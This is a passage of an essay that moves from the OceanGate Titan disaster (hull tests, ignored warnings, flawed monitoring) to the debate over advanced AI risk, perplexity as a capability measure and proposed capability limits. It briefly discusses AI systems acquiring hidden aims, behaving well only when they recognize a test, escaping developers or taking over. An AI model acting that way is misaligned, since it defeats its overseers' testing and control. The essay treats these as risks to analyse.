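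| August 2020 | OceanGate stopped the test as the model began to fail | 2,500 m | 7,500 m |

The best model of the first design failed at about a third of the calculated depth, and the 2020 model that imploded did only slightly better. Some of these failures were in the domes, which OceanGate replaced with titanium, so they don't show how strong the cylinders were. But Rush said one of the 2016 models had a delamination in its cylinder. The calculations assumed perfect geometry and perfectly aligned fibers.

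OceanGate's director of engineering proposed another model with titanium domes, which would have cost $100,000 to $150,000. The company, which in 2019 was charging $125,000 for one seat on a dive, turned the proposal down.

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected the first full-size Titan and listed 26 problems in a report on January 18, 2018. He described "very visible signs of delamination and porosity" in pieces cut from the ends of the hull's cylinder. According to Outside magazine, he called for non-destructive testing, which looks for flaws without damaging the hull, and urged OceanGate to have the American Bureau of Shipping certify the submersible. OceanGate fired him five days after his report. He filed a whistleblower complaint, but dropped it after OceanGate sued him.

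The Marine Technology Society letter came two months later. Its signatories expressed "unanimous concern" and warned that OceanGate's experimental approach could end in catastrophe. The society never formally sent the letter, but Rush saw it. The society later said in its *Message From MTS Leadership* that Rush and the committee's chair had "agreed to disagree".

Current Affairs' *The Perils of ‘Innovator’ Mindset* (2023) reports that Rush suspected such warnings came from "industry players" who wanted to keep out new competitors. Established companies do sometimes use safety rules that way. But the critics' motives did not affect whether the cut ends of the cylinder had gaps, and anyone at OceanGate could examine those ends.

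In December 2018 Rush dived alone to about 4,000 meters in the first hull. OceanGate published its case against classing in February 2019. People aboard heard cracking on several dives that spring, and in June an employee preparing for a dive noticed a hairline crack, which had started from a delamination inside the wall. The director of engineering refused to approve that summer's trips to the Titanic and lost his job soon afterward. OceanGate canceled the trips and scrapped the hull after more tests.

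### The second hull and dive 80

For the second hull, OceanGate cured each one-inch layer separately before adding the next, hoping to prevent the wrinkles that had ruined the 2020 models. This was a sensible idea, and in 2013 Boeing had suggested curing in stages. But OceanGate did not try the new process on a model before using it to make the hull that would carry passengers.

In early 2021 that hull survived a pressure test equivalent to a depth of 4,200 meters. This was evidence of strength, and a much better result than in the tests of the models. But the test depth was only 9 percent greater than the depth of the Titanic, whereas OceanGate had originally wanted a hull that would fail at 2.25 times its rated depth.

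Titan reached the wreck 13 times in 2021 and 2022. If every dive carried the same independent risk, a hull with a 1 in 20 chance of failing each time would still complete 13 dives about half the time. Even at 1 in 5, it would do so about 5 percent of the time. If damage accumulates, the risk rises, because each successful dive uses up part of the hull's life.

On July 15, 2022, at the end of dive 80, people inside Titan and in a small boat nearby heard a loud bang. The sensors recorded a burst of sound and a sudden jump in strain, which is how much the hull deforms under load. Passengers were told that the hull had shifted in its metal frame. After looking at the data, Rush told his director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens."

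Until then, strain in the hull had risen in a straight line with depth. On the next three dives, some gauges showed a curve over the first 500 meters and a straight line below that. The NTSB's investigators concluded that layers of the hull had separated. Near the surface, the loose layers could respond differently to pressure, but deeper down they behaved much like an intact wall.

OceanGate had these readings but plotted them against time, which made dives hard to compare. NTSB investigators saw the change when they plotted strain against depth, a standard method in materials testing.

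### What acoustic monitoring can detect

Fibers and resin give off bursts of sound as they crack, so sensors on a hull can detect damage as it happens. There was some reason to trust this kind of monitoring. In the March 2016 test, acoustic sensors had picked up signs of the coming implosion, and monitoring had allowed OceanGate to stop the August 2020 test in time. In June 2018 an outside engineer wrote that Titan's system should detect an approaching failure early enough to prevent a catastrophe.

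Engineers can learn how much strength a hull retains after a given amount of noise only by recording similar hulls until they fail, and OceanGate had never done so with a hull made in separately cured layers. It set its thresholds from the cracked first hull and the 2020 models. A signal above 5,000 on a scale of 32,000 counted as a "hit", and the display turned yellow at 30 hits in a dive and red above 50. The count restarted on every dive and excluded anything that happened at the surface. Three of the eight acoustic sensors registered nothing on any 2022 dive for which data survive.

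A warning also had to come early enough for the pilot to act. Titan's ascent from the wreck to the surface was planned to take two and a half hours, so reducing the pressure by a tenth would have taken about 15 minutes. Lochridge feared that the system might give only milliseconds of warning. A University of Washington engineer who had worked on the project told the Coast Guard that the data could help people decide between dives whether to retire the hull, but the system was not designed to predict an imminent implosion. The strain readings after dive 80 support that view, since they gave reason to retire the hull eleven months before it failed.

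### What the investigators found

After the 2022 season, OceanGate left Titan outdoors in Newfoundland for part of the winter. In 2023 it towed the vessel behind a ship, about 2,900 nautical miles in total, instead of carrying it on deck. On dive 88, the first deep dive of the year, the hull failed at about 3,346 meters, under roughly 4,930 pounds per square inch. In 2021 the hull had withstood the equivalent of 4,200 meters, so it had lost at least a fifth of its strength.

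The Coast Guard published its findings in August 2025 and called the deaths preventable. It blamed, among other things, inadequate design and testing, the failure to study the hull's cycle life, overreliance on the monitoring system, and a workplace where people feared being fired for raising concerns. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the investigators said Rush would probably have faced criminal charges if he had lived.

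The NTSB released more detail on the material in October. Air pockets made up about 2.7 percent of the cylinder's volume. Gaps in the glue between layers were up to 0.6 inches long. Workers had also ground some wrinkles flat during construction. The wreckage had split between the first and second layers and between the third and fourth, where the glue had the most gaps. Rubbing marks showed that the first and second layers had separated before the implosion. The NTSB concluded that the hull had probably delaminated at the end of dive 80, suffered further damage from an unknown cause after dive 82, and then buckled.

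The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* (2026) puts more weight on gradual wear, concluding that the cylinder probably failed progressively as damage built up on every dive. The two accounts differ on how much harm came from ordinary dives and how much from storage and towing. OceanGate could not have settled this either, because it had not tested how any of these affected the hull.

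### Whether new designs can fit old rules

Rush had a point about the rules. No recognized standard existed for carbon-fiber submersible hulls, and an agency would probably have taken years to assess such a hull. If every new material had to satisfy rules written for steel, useful inventions would arrive late or never. Cheaper submersibles could have helped scientists as well as tourists.

The argument from innovation is a good reason to let inventors test unusual designs and to have agencies approve them faster. It supports a higher estimate of the benefit B of building Titan, but has no bearing on the accident probability p. It is also an argument against certification, not against testing. OceanGate could have built models by its new process, loaded them repeatedly and measured when they broke, all without involving any agency. A certifier would have asked for this kind of evidence, but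 the hull's designers needed it too.

OceanGate compared itself to SpaceX, saying that SpaceX relied on experienced insiders to validate its work. But NASA certified SpaceX's crew capsule in 2020, before the capsule's regular flights with astronauts began.

Classification societies also have procedures for new technology, and at least one radical submersible went through them. Victor Vescovo, a Texas businessman, commissioned Limiting Factor, a two-person titanium sphere surrounded by buoyant foam. Perrottet mentioned it in the same article in which Rush complained that regulation had stopped innovation. By then Vescovo had taken it to 27,000 feet (about 8,200 meters), and in 2019 he reached the deepest point in the ocean. DNV classed it for dives to 11,000 meters, where the pressure is almost three times that at the Titanic.

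The comparison with Limiting Factor is limited because engineers had decades of experience with titanium spheres, and Limiting Factor held two people while Titan held five. Its classification shows that a novel vessel can pass, but not that a carbon-fiber cylinder would have passed. DNV might well have refused to class Titan, and its reasons would have been useful to anyone thinking of boarding.

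### Passengers who accepted the risk

In a 2022 interview, Rush said that "at some point safety is just pure waste" and that diving was "a risk-reward question". *A deep sea implosion rocks the safety world*, an article in the workplace safety magazine ISHN, points out that people often quote the first remark without the second. The second remark is reasonable. Climbers accept a substantial chance of death on high mountains, and Starr's records suggested that people tolerate much larger risks when they choose them. An adult who wants to see the Titanic may have a right to take the same kind of risk.

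But Rush also said in that interview that he could do it just as safely by breaking the rules. This was a claim about p, and passengers who believed it agreed to a much smaller risk than they took. The Coast Guard found that he had persistently misrepresented Titan as indestructible.

People can consent to a risk without knowing its exact probability. OceanGate could have told passengers in 2023 that nobody knew how many dives the hull would last, that it had passed a test only 9 percent beyond the depth of the wreck, that both models built before it had failed or begun to fail well short of that depth, and that the hull's strain readings had changed after a loud bang. Some people might still have gone. Their consent would then have been a strong argument against forbidding the trip, though the hull would have been just as weak.

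Such a defense also covers only the people who agree to the risk, which limits its use for technologies that could harm everyone, as critics fear advanced AI could. Titan's risks extended beyond its passengers too. Eleven ships and four aircraft searched more than 12,000 square nautical miles of the North Atlantic, and one ship's crew destroyed a remotely operated vehicle by sending it almost 1,000 meters below its rated depth.

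## Arguments about progress in the debate over advanced AI

Rush's passengers could refuse to board, but some researchers fear that an AI system could kill people who never agreed to take any risk, perhaps everyone on earth. They are mostly worried about superintelligence, an AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly every field.

Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts public positions on AI into hype, doom, denial and normalcy. But nearly all the writers in this part of the debate, including those most afraid of AI, think technology has made human life much better. They disagree about what that record implies for a technology that is still being developed.

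### Andreessen's manifesto

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that lasting growth can come only from technology, because populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited. He lists problems that inventions have solved, such as darkness (electric light) and pandemics (vaccines), and concludes that more technology can solve any material problem.

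In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), Marc Andreessen calls AI "a universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire. He argues that slowing it down will therefore cost lives, and he calls deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He also claims that a sixty-year campaign has demoralized society, and he lists "existential risk" and "risk management" among its slogans.

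Most of this concerns the benefit B. The claim about lives is also a fair point about delay, like the deaths from coal smoke while a reactor waits for its license. But it has to be weighed against the danger. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent 1 percent of those deaths, so that a year's delay costs 600,000 lives. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of AI killing all 8 billion of them by more than

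600,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0075 percent

or about 1 in 13,000. Even if AI would prevent every death, the break-even figure would be only about 1 in 130. Someone who puts the whole danger at one in a million should agree with Andreessen that delay kills. Someone who puts it at 10 percent, and thinks a year of safety research would remove a tenth of that, should want the delay. Vaccines and electric light do not help to choose between these estimates.

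Andreessen does make one claim about control, writing that "All the machines work for us" and that people will always be the masters of technology. If that were true of every future machine, it would largely answer the physical safety question. But he infers it from past machines, and people did not always control even those. MCAS, for example, crashed two airliners while doing what Boeing had programmed it to do.

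He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that inventors keep only about 2 percent of the value they create, which he takes as proof that innovation is philanthropic. The harm a technology does can also fall mostly on people other than its maker. If a company causes an accident that kills millions of people, it can lose no more than it is worth, so it has less reason to prevent the accident than the people at risk do.

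### Specific questions and general answers

Matthew Yglesias, who writes the newsletter Slow Boring, uses the term "Techno-Optimist's Fallacy" for inferring that each new technology is good because technology as a whole is beneficial. This is again the fallacy of division. He had abandoned several drafts of an article about it because he doubted that anybody really committed it, but he changed his mind when he read the manifesto.

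Yglesias answers with counterexamples. Chemists have become much better at making fentanyl, and he is sure that Andreessen's friends in San Francisco do not welcome this. Drying herbs and making matches were useful discoveries, but cigarettes were not. Nobody wants Walmart to sell tactical nuclear weapons. He also questions Andreessen's claim that people invented the internet to cure isolation, since its creators had other purposes and people do not seem any less isolated. He concludes that nobody can answer specific questions "at such a high level of generality".

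Andreessen could accept all of these examples without changing his mind about AI. They refute the rule that every technology is good, but they don't show whether AI is good, because the harm from fentanyl is no better evidence about AI than the benefits of vaccines.

One of Yglesias's readers proposed a better version of techno-optimism, which holds that some technologies are bad but that activists and officials are poor judges of which ones. This is a claim about institutions that people can check. The slow hearings over American reactors support it. The FAA also judged badly when it let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash, but its mistake was to allow too much. And even if regulators are poor judges, companies may be worse, as OceanGate was when it reviewed its own strain data and dived again.

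### "Technology is good" as a default

A deeper objection is that "technology" is too mixed a category to forecast from. It includes insulin, hair clips, computer viruses and nerve gas, which have very little in common. AI is a technology, but one could also class it as a weapon or, if it becomes capable enough, as a new kind of mind, and each label suggests a different forecast.

The best defense of the general argument is that "technology is good" works as a default, like "lying is wrong." People who follow the rule against lying know it has exceptions, but they want a strong reason before making one. Many people also seem to distrust new inventions while happily using those from ten years ago, so a rule that makes them stop and think may improve their judgment.

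The general argument for technological progress is a sensible rule of thumb, but it implies only that a new technology will probably do more good than harm. A technology with a 90 percent chance of bringing great abundance and a 10 percent chance of killing everyone easily meets that standard. Someone can therefore consistently believe that AI will probably be the best invention in history and that building it now is far too dangerous.

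The stakes also affect how much evidence is needed to override the default. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 technology in 1,000 could cause a global catastrophe. To make it more likely than not that AI is one of them, the evidence would have to be about 1,000 times as probable if AI is dangerous as if it is not. A factor of about 10 would raise the chance to 1 percent. Two people can therefore share the default and the evidence and still disagree, because one asks whether AI is probably safe and the other asks whether the danger is small enough to accept.

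The record of past technologies used to support the default is also less impressive than it looks. People who praise progress tend to leave out chemical and biological weapons, which governments have banned. If 5 technologies in 100 were terrible, leaving them out would turn a 95 percent record into a perfect one. The record also contains no technology that wiped out humanity, but this would be true whether past risks were high or low, because nobody would be left to record an extinction.

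Those who defend judging advanced AI by the record of technology in general reply that there is no superintelligence to test, so only the broader category has data. They add that more cases make an estimate more reliable. But extra cases help only if they resemble the new one, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed.

Another defense compares AI to a bone marrow transplant that kills two patients in three. A patient who will certainly die without the transplant should accept it. But doctors know what happens to untreated patients because they have seen many. Anyone making the comparison would have to show that, without advanced AI, humanity is likely to perish before a safer version could be built.

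### Aaronson and the opponents of nuclear power

The record of people who gave warnings may be more useful here than the record of technology. In February 2023, Scott Aaronson's *Should GPT exist?* used the record of past warnings to defend language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Aaronson is a computer scientist who was then working at OpenAI on ways to identify AI-written text.

He recalls that the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s felt sure they were saving the world. He argues that by making reactors slow and expensive to build, they forced countries to burn more fossil fuel and helped cause climate change. He thinks their certainty could not have been more misplaced, so he declines to endorse anyone's detailed story about the future of AI, whether it ends in paradise or extinction.

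This is a good argument against certainty on either side. Styrikovich was just as certain when he called Soviet reactors "perfectly safe" six years before Chernobyl. The argument is a weaker reason to think the warnings about AI are false. The activists' worst mistake was to ignore what would replace the reactors, so the main lesson for opponents of AI is to say what they expect to happen without it.

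In principle, someone could estimate a base rate by counting how often past warnings came true. The count should separate general fears from warnings that described how a system would fail. The Kurchatov Institute's letter about the control rods, Dunn's memo about the relief valve and Lochridge's report on Titan all identified real weaknesses, but people remember them because accidents followed. To estimate a rate, the count would also have to include equally specific warnings that weren't followed by accidents.

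Aaronson also suggests judging AI by the harm it has done. As far as he knew in early 2023, ChatGPT had killed nobody. He asked whether wonder should outweigh fear until the harm reached 0.001 percent of what people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. Cars kill about 1.2 million people a year, so his threshold is about a dozen deaths a year. That is quite strict for harms that build up gradually, but it gives no protection against an accident that is catastrophic the first time it happens. The Boeing 737 MAX, for example, would have passed this test until its first fatal crash in October 2018.

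He says his "Faust parameter", the highest chance of existential catastrophe he would accept in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, might be as high as 0.02. With 8 billion people alive, that equals 160 million expected deaths. A 0.02 chance is also nearly 7,000 times the limit of three in a million that Compton reportedly set for the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

The Faust parameter measures how much danger Aaronson would tolerate and does not estimate the actual danger. One of his readers replied that nobody could reasonably put the actual chance of doom below 0.3. If that were right, the risk would exceed Aaronson's limit, and he would have to oppose going ahead.

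Aaronson expected that any AI capable enough to terrify him would also be able to prove deep theorems, such as the Riemann hypothesis. By his reasoning, an AI with the ability he hopes for may also be dangerous.

### Alexander and bets that risk everything

Scott Alexander replied to Aaronson in *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023), a post on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. He accepted the point about nuclear power and added that reviews meant to prevent harm had also made housing scarce. He agreed that technology as a whole is "a great bet", but argued that a gambler with good odds still has to decide how much to stake.

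The Kelly criterion is a formula for that decision. If a bet pays even money and the chance of winning is w, a gambler who plays many rounds should stake the fraction 2w − 1 of their money each time. With a 75 percent chance of winning, that is half. Starting from $1, the results after ten rounds are:

| | Stake half each time | Stake everything each time |
|---|---|---|
| Average result | $9.31 | $57.67 |
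| Median result | $6.41 | $0 |
| Chance of ending with nothing | 0% | 94% |

Staking everything has the higher average payoff only because of a 6 percent chance of ending with $1,024. Alexander's rule is that "you never bet everything you've got on a bet", and he argues that pursuing a technology that could destroy the world breaks this rule. If people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going badly, they will suffer some accidents and gain several great inventions. If they try ten that each have an even chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all ten is 1 in 1,024.

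His readers raised several good objections. Some pointed out that the formula maximizes the logarithm of wealth. A person who values every extra dollar equally should stake everything each time, despite the likely ruin. Taken literally, the logarithm also makes losing everything infinitely bad, so it would forbid any technology with the slightest chance of ending humanity, which hardly anyone would accept. The criterion therefore explains why ruin deserves special weight, but not what value of p is acceptable. At Aaronson's limit of 2 percent, ten gambles in a row would leave an 82 percent chance of survival.

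Other readers thought the formula favored AI research because AI consists of many projects, and people can fund a few, see how they turn out and then decide whether to continue. Fermi likewise withdrew his control rod in steps so that he could check the result of each one before going on. This approach works when the early failures are survivable and resemble the later ones. That has to be shown for AI systems, as Fermi showed it for his pile.

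A third group argued that giving up AI is also an all-or-nothing bet, since it stakes everything on the critics being right. That is true of a permanent ban but not of a pause, which can end, although restrictions often last longer than intended. Another reader observed that nobody can avoid the risk just by declining to build advanced AI, because somebody else may build it.

The hardest objection for Alexander was that opponents of nuclear power had also thought their technology was the exception, and may have put similar odds on disaster. His argument shows what follows if AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone. The argument raises L, the loss from an accident, to the highest possible value, but p, the probability of an accident, still needs separate evidence.

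### Supporters of technology who make an exception

Yudkowsky and his co-author, Nate Soares, answer the charge that they are hostile to technology in *Are you anti-technology?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It*. They support nuclear energy, cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) and research to make humans more intelligent. They would let informed customers risk their own lives on a mad invention. They even approve of London's decision to burn coal during industrialization, despite the lung disease it caused, because the whole society became richer.

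They make an exception for superintelligence because, they argue, gambling with the whole species is different from gambling with the life of a customer or a bystander. They add that the field is "woefully immature" and that the odds are awful.

These are two separate claims. The claim about scope concerns L, and most people would grant it if they thought extinction was possible. The claim that the field is immature and the odds are awful concerns p, and Yudkowsky and Soares need technical arguments to support it. Their enthusiasm for nuclear power suggests that they are not simply afraid of new things, but they could still be wrong about AI.

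Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute to promote the study of progress, takes a milder position from the same starting point. He regards safety as an achievement of progress. Life became safer because people worked on particular dangers, and he sees work on the dangers of AI as part of that tradition. Reactors and airliners did become safer this way, but engineers often did the work only after people had died, and Yudkowsky and Soares fear that there would be no second attempt with superintelligence.

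### Analogies that point to danger

People who fear AI use general arguments too. Yglesias compares superintelligence to advanced aliens who will land tomorrow, and recalls what happened to the peoples of the Americas when ocean-going ships arrived. Aaronson also describes language models as an alien, but observes that this one has not drawn a weapon and advises people to hold their fire. The comparison supports both reactions because it leaves out what matters: whether AI systems would have aims of their own and whether people could stop them. European diseases also caused many of the deaths in the Americas, so even that case does not show the effect of better technology alone.

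Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, warn policymakers about an "analogy trap". They argue that treating AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure leads to overlapping and contradictory rules.

The comparison with evolution in Yudkowsky and Soares's book comes closer to describing a mechanism. Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, yet humans came to want other things and invented contraception. Developers train AI systems by rewarding certain outputs, so the systems might likewise acquire aims that match the rewards during training but depart from them later.

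In a hazard analysis, this would be an entry on the list of ways the system could fail. It does not show how often the failure would happen. Developers can also examine a system, test it and start again, which evolution could not do.

The analogy applies to every AI that developers train in this way, so it cannot show that one system is safer than another. The history of electricity has the same limitation, since it was the same for the plus reactor and the minus reactor. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that they need a general argument because their conclusion covers every superintelligence built by present methods. This reply is fair if the cause of the danger is present in every case. For example, all power reactors produce decay heat, and an engineer can rely on that before seeing the plans. It is much less certain that all trained systems would acquire dangerous aims.

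Critics of the book complain that it offers analogies and an imagined takeover instead of testable evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares respond to such doubts by distinguishing easy predictions from hard ones. A novice playing a chess champion can predict who will win, but not which moves the champion will make. They think the outcome of superintelligence is easy to predict, while its date and details are hard.

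The chess prediction is easy partly because champions have already beaten thousands of novices. There is no such record for superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares believe that nobody would survive the first conflict with one. Researchers can still test some steps in the argument, such as whether training gives present systems unintended aims and whether the systems hide them. Until the results of such tests are much clearer, the book's title expresses more confidence than its evidence supports.

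### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both the hopes and the fears about superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. The word "normal" makes this sound like an appeal to history. In a later guide in their newsletter of the same name, they wrote that they had not meant to trivialize the task of adapting to AI, and that the title would ideally have been "AI as Technology."

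Their central claims are about how AI spreads. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products and adopting those products, and argue that each has its own speed limit. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and revising the software, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people. Companies also leave much of what they know unwritten, so an AI cannot learn it just by reading.

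Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects of AI to take decades. Forty percent of American adults took up generative AI within two years, while half that share took up personal computers within three. They give this difference little weight because trying a chatbot costs much less than buying a computer. They also made two testable predictions, that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

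Narayanan and Kapoor use history to estimate how long a new technology takes to raise productivity, and their argument doesn't require technology to have been good for people. Electric power took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central station to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize their workers. This is a better use of the past than Andreessen's list because it identifies a cause of delay that may also affect AI. However, AI might be able to do some of the reorganizing itself, which dynamos could not.

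Slow adoption does not protect people from every danger. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but not about risk. An attacker can use AI without waiting for any organization to change, and an AI that escaped from its developer during testing would not depend on adoption either. For misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a separate argument that defenders can gain as much from AI as attackers do. For example, defenders have had free tools for decades that find software flaws far faster than people can.

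Narayanan and Kapoor argue that trials would catch unintended aims. A robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly would be sent back for repair long before anyone trusted it with something important. But trials can miss serious flaws, as they did with MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX flight-control software that passed certification. An AI that behaved well only when it recognized a test would be even harder to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an important engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a system from the inside.

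"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, meaning a disaster caused by an AI acting against its developers' intentions, a "speculative risk", because the true risk may be zero and research could settle the matter. It gives the example of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. This is a good reason to do the research, but it does not make the danger any smaller in the meantime. If people can't tell whether a particular system is safe, they should find out before anyone starts it.

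In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project reject the category of speculative risk, along with the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without giving it the right aims. A LessWrong writer complained in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that people like *AI as Normal Technology* mainly because they want it to be true. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

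The most recent statement of the normal-technology view gives more weight to AI's power than earlier versions did. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They sort opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its effects seriously. This puts many AI executives in the same group as some of their fiercest critics, because both expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Defenders of existing institutions recognize the obstacles and want to keep them.

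Kapoor and colleagues want to study the obstacles and remove those that do no good. If AI finds new drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years, they would ask how to make the trials faster. They have also begun to test whether AI systems can do open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the systems wrote. This is evidence about actual systems, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as the systems improve. But the test measures ability more than safety, since an AI that writes poor papers might still be good at breaking into computers.

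### Who has to prove what

With so little agreement on p, much of the argument is about who should have to prove their case. Andreessen attacks the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that people should hold back a technology until they have good evidence that it is safe. He says it would have blocked almost all progress since the discovery of fire, and he blames it for the failure to build more nuclear plants.

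Narayanan and Kapoor give a more careful reason to put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They argue that nobody can calculate the risk from AI because there is no useful reference class or precise model, and that expert estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They say a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

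In the 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor add that a restriction needs a stronger justification if it comes before any harm has occurred, if it falls on companies that did not cause the harm, or if it bypasses normal lawmaking. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later reversed these policies, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather protect hospitals and power grids from attack, and screen orders for synthetic DNA, than control who can have powerful AI. They expect such controls to delay access by a few months at most, because freely available models soon catch up.

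The encryption case is a fair warning about giving governments new powers. The argument from ignorance is weaker, because if nobody can justify a high estimate of the risk, nobody can justify a low one either. If a company said that no one could calculate its proposed reactor's accident risk, regulators would not treat that as a reason to license it.

Both sides can also appeal to freedom. A company that builds a superintelligence in the belief that it would be safe makes people who reasonably reject that belief live with the consequences. Societies have usually put the burden of proof on the builder when an accident could kill many people who had not agreed to the risk, as with airliners and reactors, and on the critic when people could easily correct mistakes. Advanced AI includes systems of both kinds, so a single rule would probably be wrong.

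Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop, for instance whether they would also ban freely available models or limit the movement of researchers. This is a reasonable request, and opponents could answer a similar one by naming a test result that would persuade them to hold a system back.

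## What a safety analysis of an advanced AI system can show

In January 2025 Yudkowsky compared AI developers unfavorably with the operators of the Chernobyl reactor. The operators had a theory of chain reactions, written operating limits, instruments, an emergency shutdown and supervisors outside the plant. All five were flawed, but an engineer assessing the safety of a particular AI system would ask for the same five things. By December 2026 AI companies had published enough about their methods to show roughly how many of the five exist for AI systems.

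The harm a model can do depends on what it can reach, so a safety analysis has to cover its tools, permissions and monitoring as well as the model itself, which is the trained program that produces text or actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. Researchers first train and test it in a sealed environment, then employees use it for ordinary work, and finally the public does. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a model at the second stage can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, which OpenAI considers a major change in risk. Evidence from the sealed environment does not automatically apply at the second stage, just as Boeing's failure analysis of MCAS did not automatically apply once the design changed.

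### What the theory predicts

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text, called a token, across an enormous collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, developers reward it for useful behavior, such as solving science problems or writing code that works.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Suppose that a sentence has four tokens, and that the model gave the ones that actually appeared probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplied together, these make 1/256. The fourth root of that is 1/4, which is the model's typical probability for the right token, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. The model was as uncertain as somebody choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually quote the logarithm:

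log-perplexity = −(ln 1/2 + ln 1/4 + ln 1/8 + ln 1/4) ÷ 4 = 1.39

They also call this number the pretraining loss. A lower loss means better predictions.

Developers can forecast a new model's loss quite well from the computing power and data they plan to use. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool for this reason (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Predicting what the model will be able to do from its loss is much harder. The figures below are OpenAI's, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The two middle columns assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

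| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | about 50% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

GPT-3.5 was the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Someone who knew only that a later model would raise the figure from 37 percent to 47 percent could hardly have guessed that it would do original mathematics. Yudkowsky made this point when OpenAI published the figures, replying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

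OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that progress in prediction drives most of the surprising new abilities. But he writes of the abilities to expect between 0.68 and 0.70, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

Fermi could calculate in advance the layer at which his pile would become critical. AI developers can extend their curve too, but nobody knows which value on it, if any, marks the point where people would lose control. *If Anyone Builds It* claims that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood chain reactions, which is fair on this evidence. With a good theory, developers would know which measurement to watch and when to stop, but the theory would not be enough by itself. The RBMK's designers had a good theory and still misjudged how steam would affect the reactor.

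### The proposal to cap perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits are an attempt to deal with p, and would loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman also list AI's benefits, such as faster science and new treatments for diseases, which belong to B, and conclude that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

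They suggest perplexity as a shared measure, calling it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they do not say where that limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that did not. Pachocki had made a similar proposal a week earlier, in which companies would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a definite milestone.

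Kaplan replied on December 4 with three objections. The first is that pretraining loss leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning. His evidence includes four OpenAI models, which are compared in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post. Their scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
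|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

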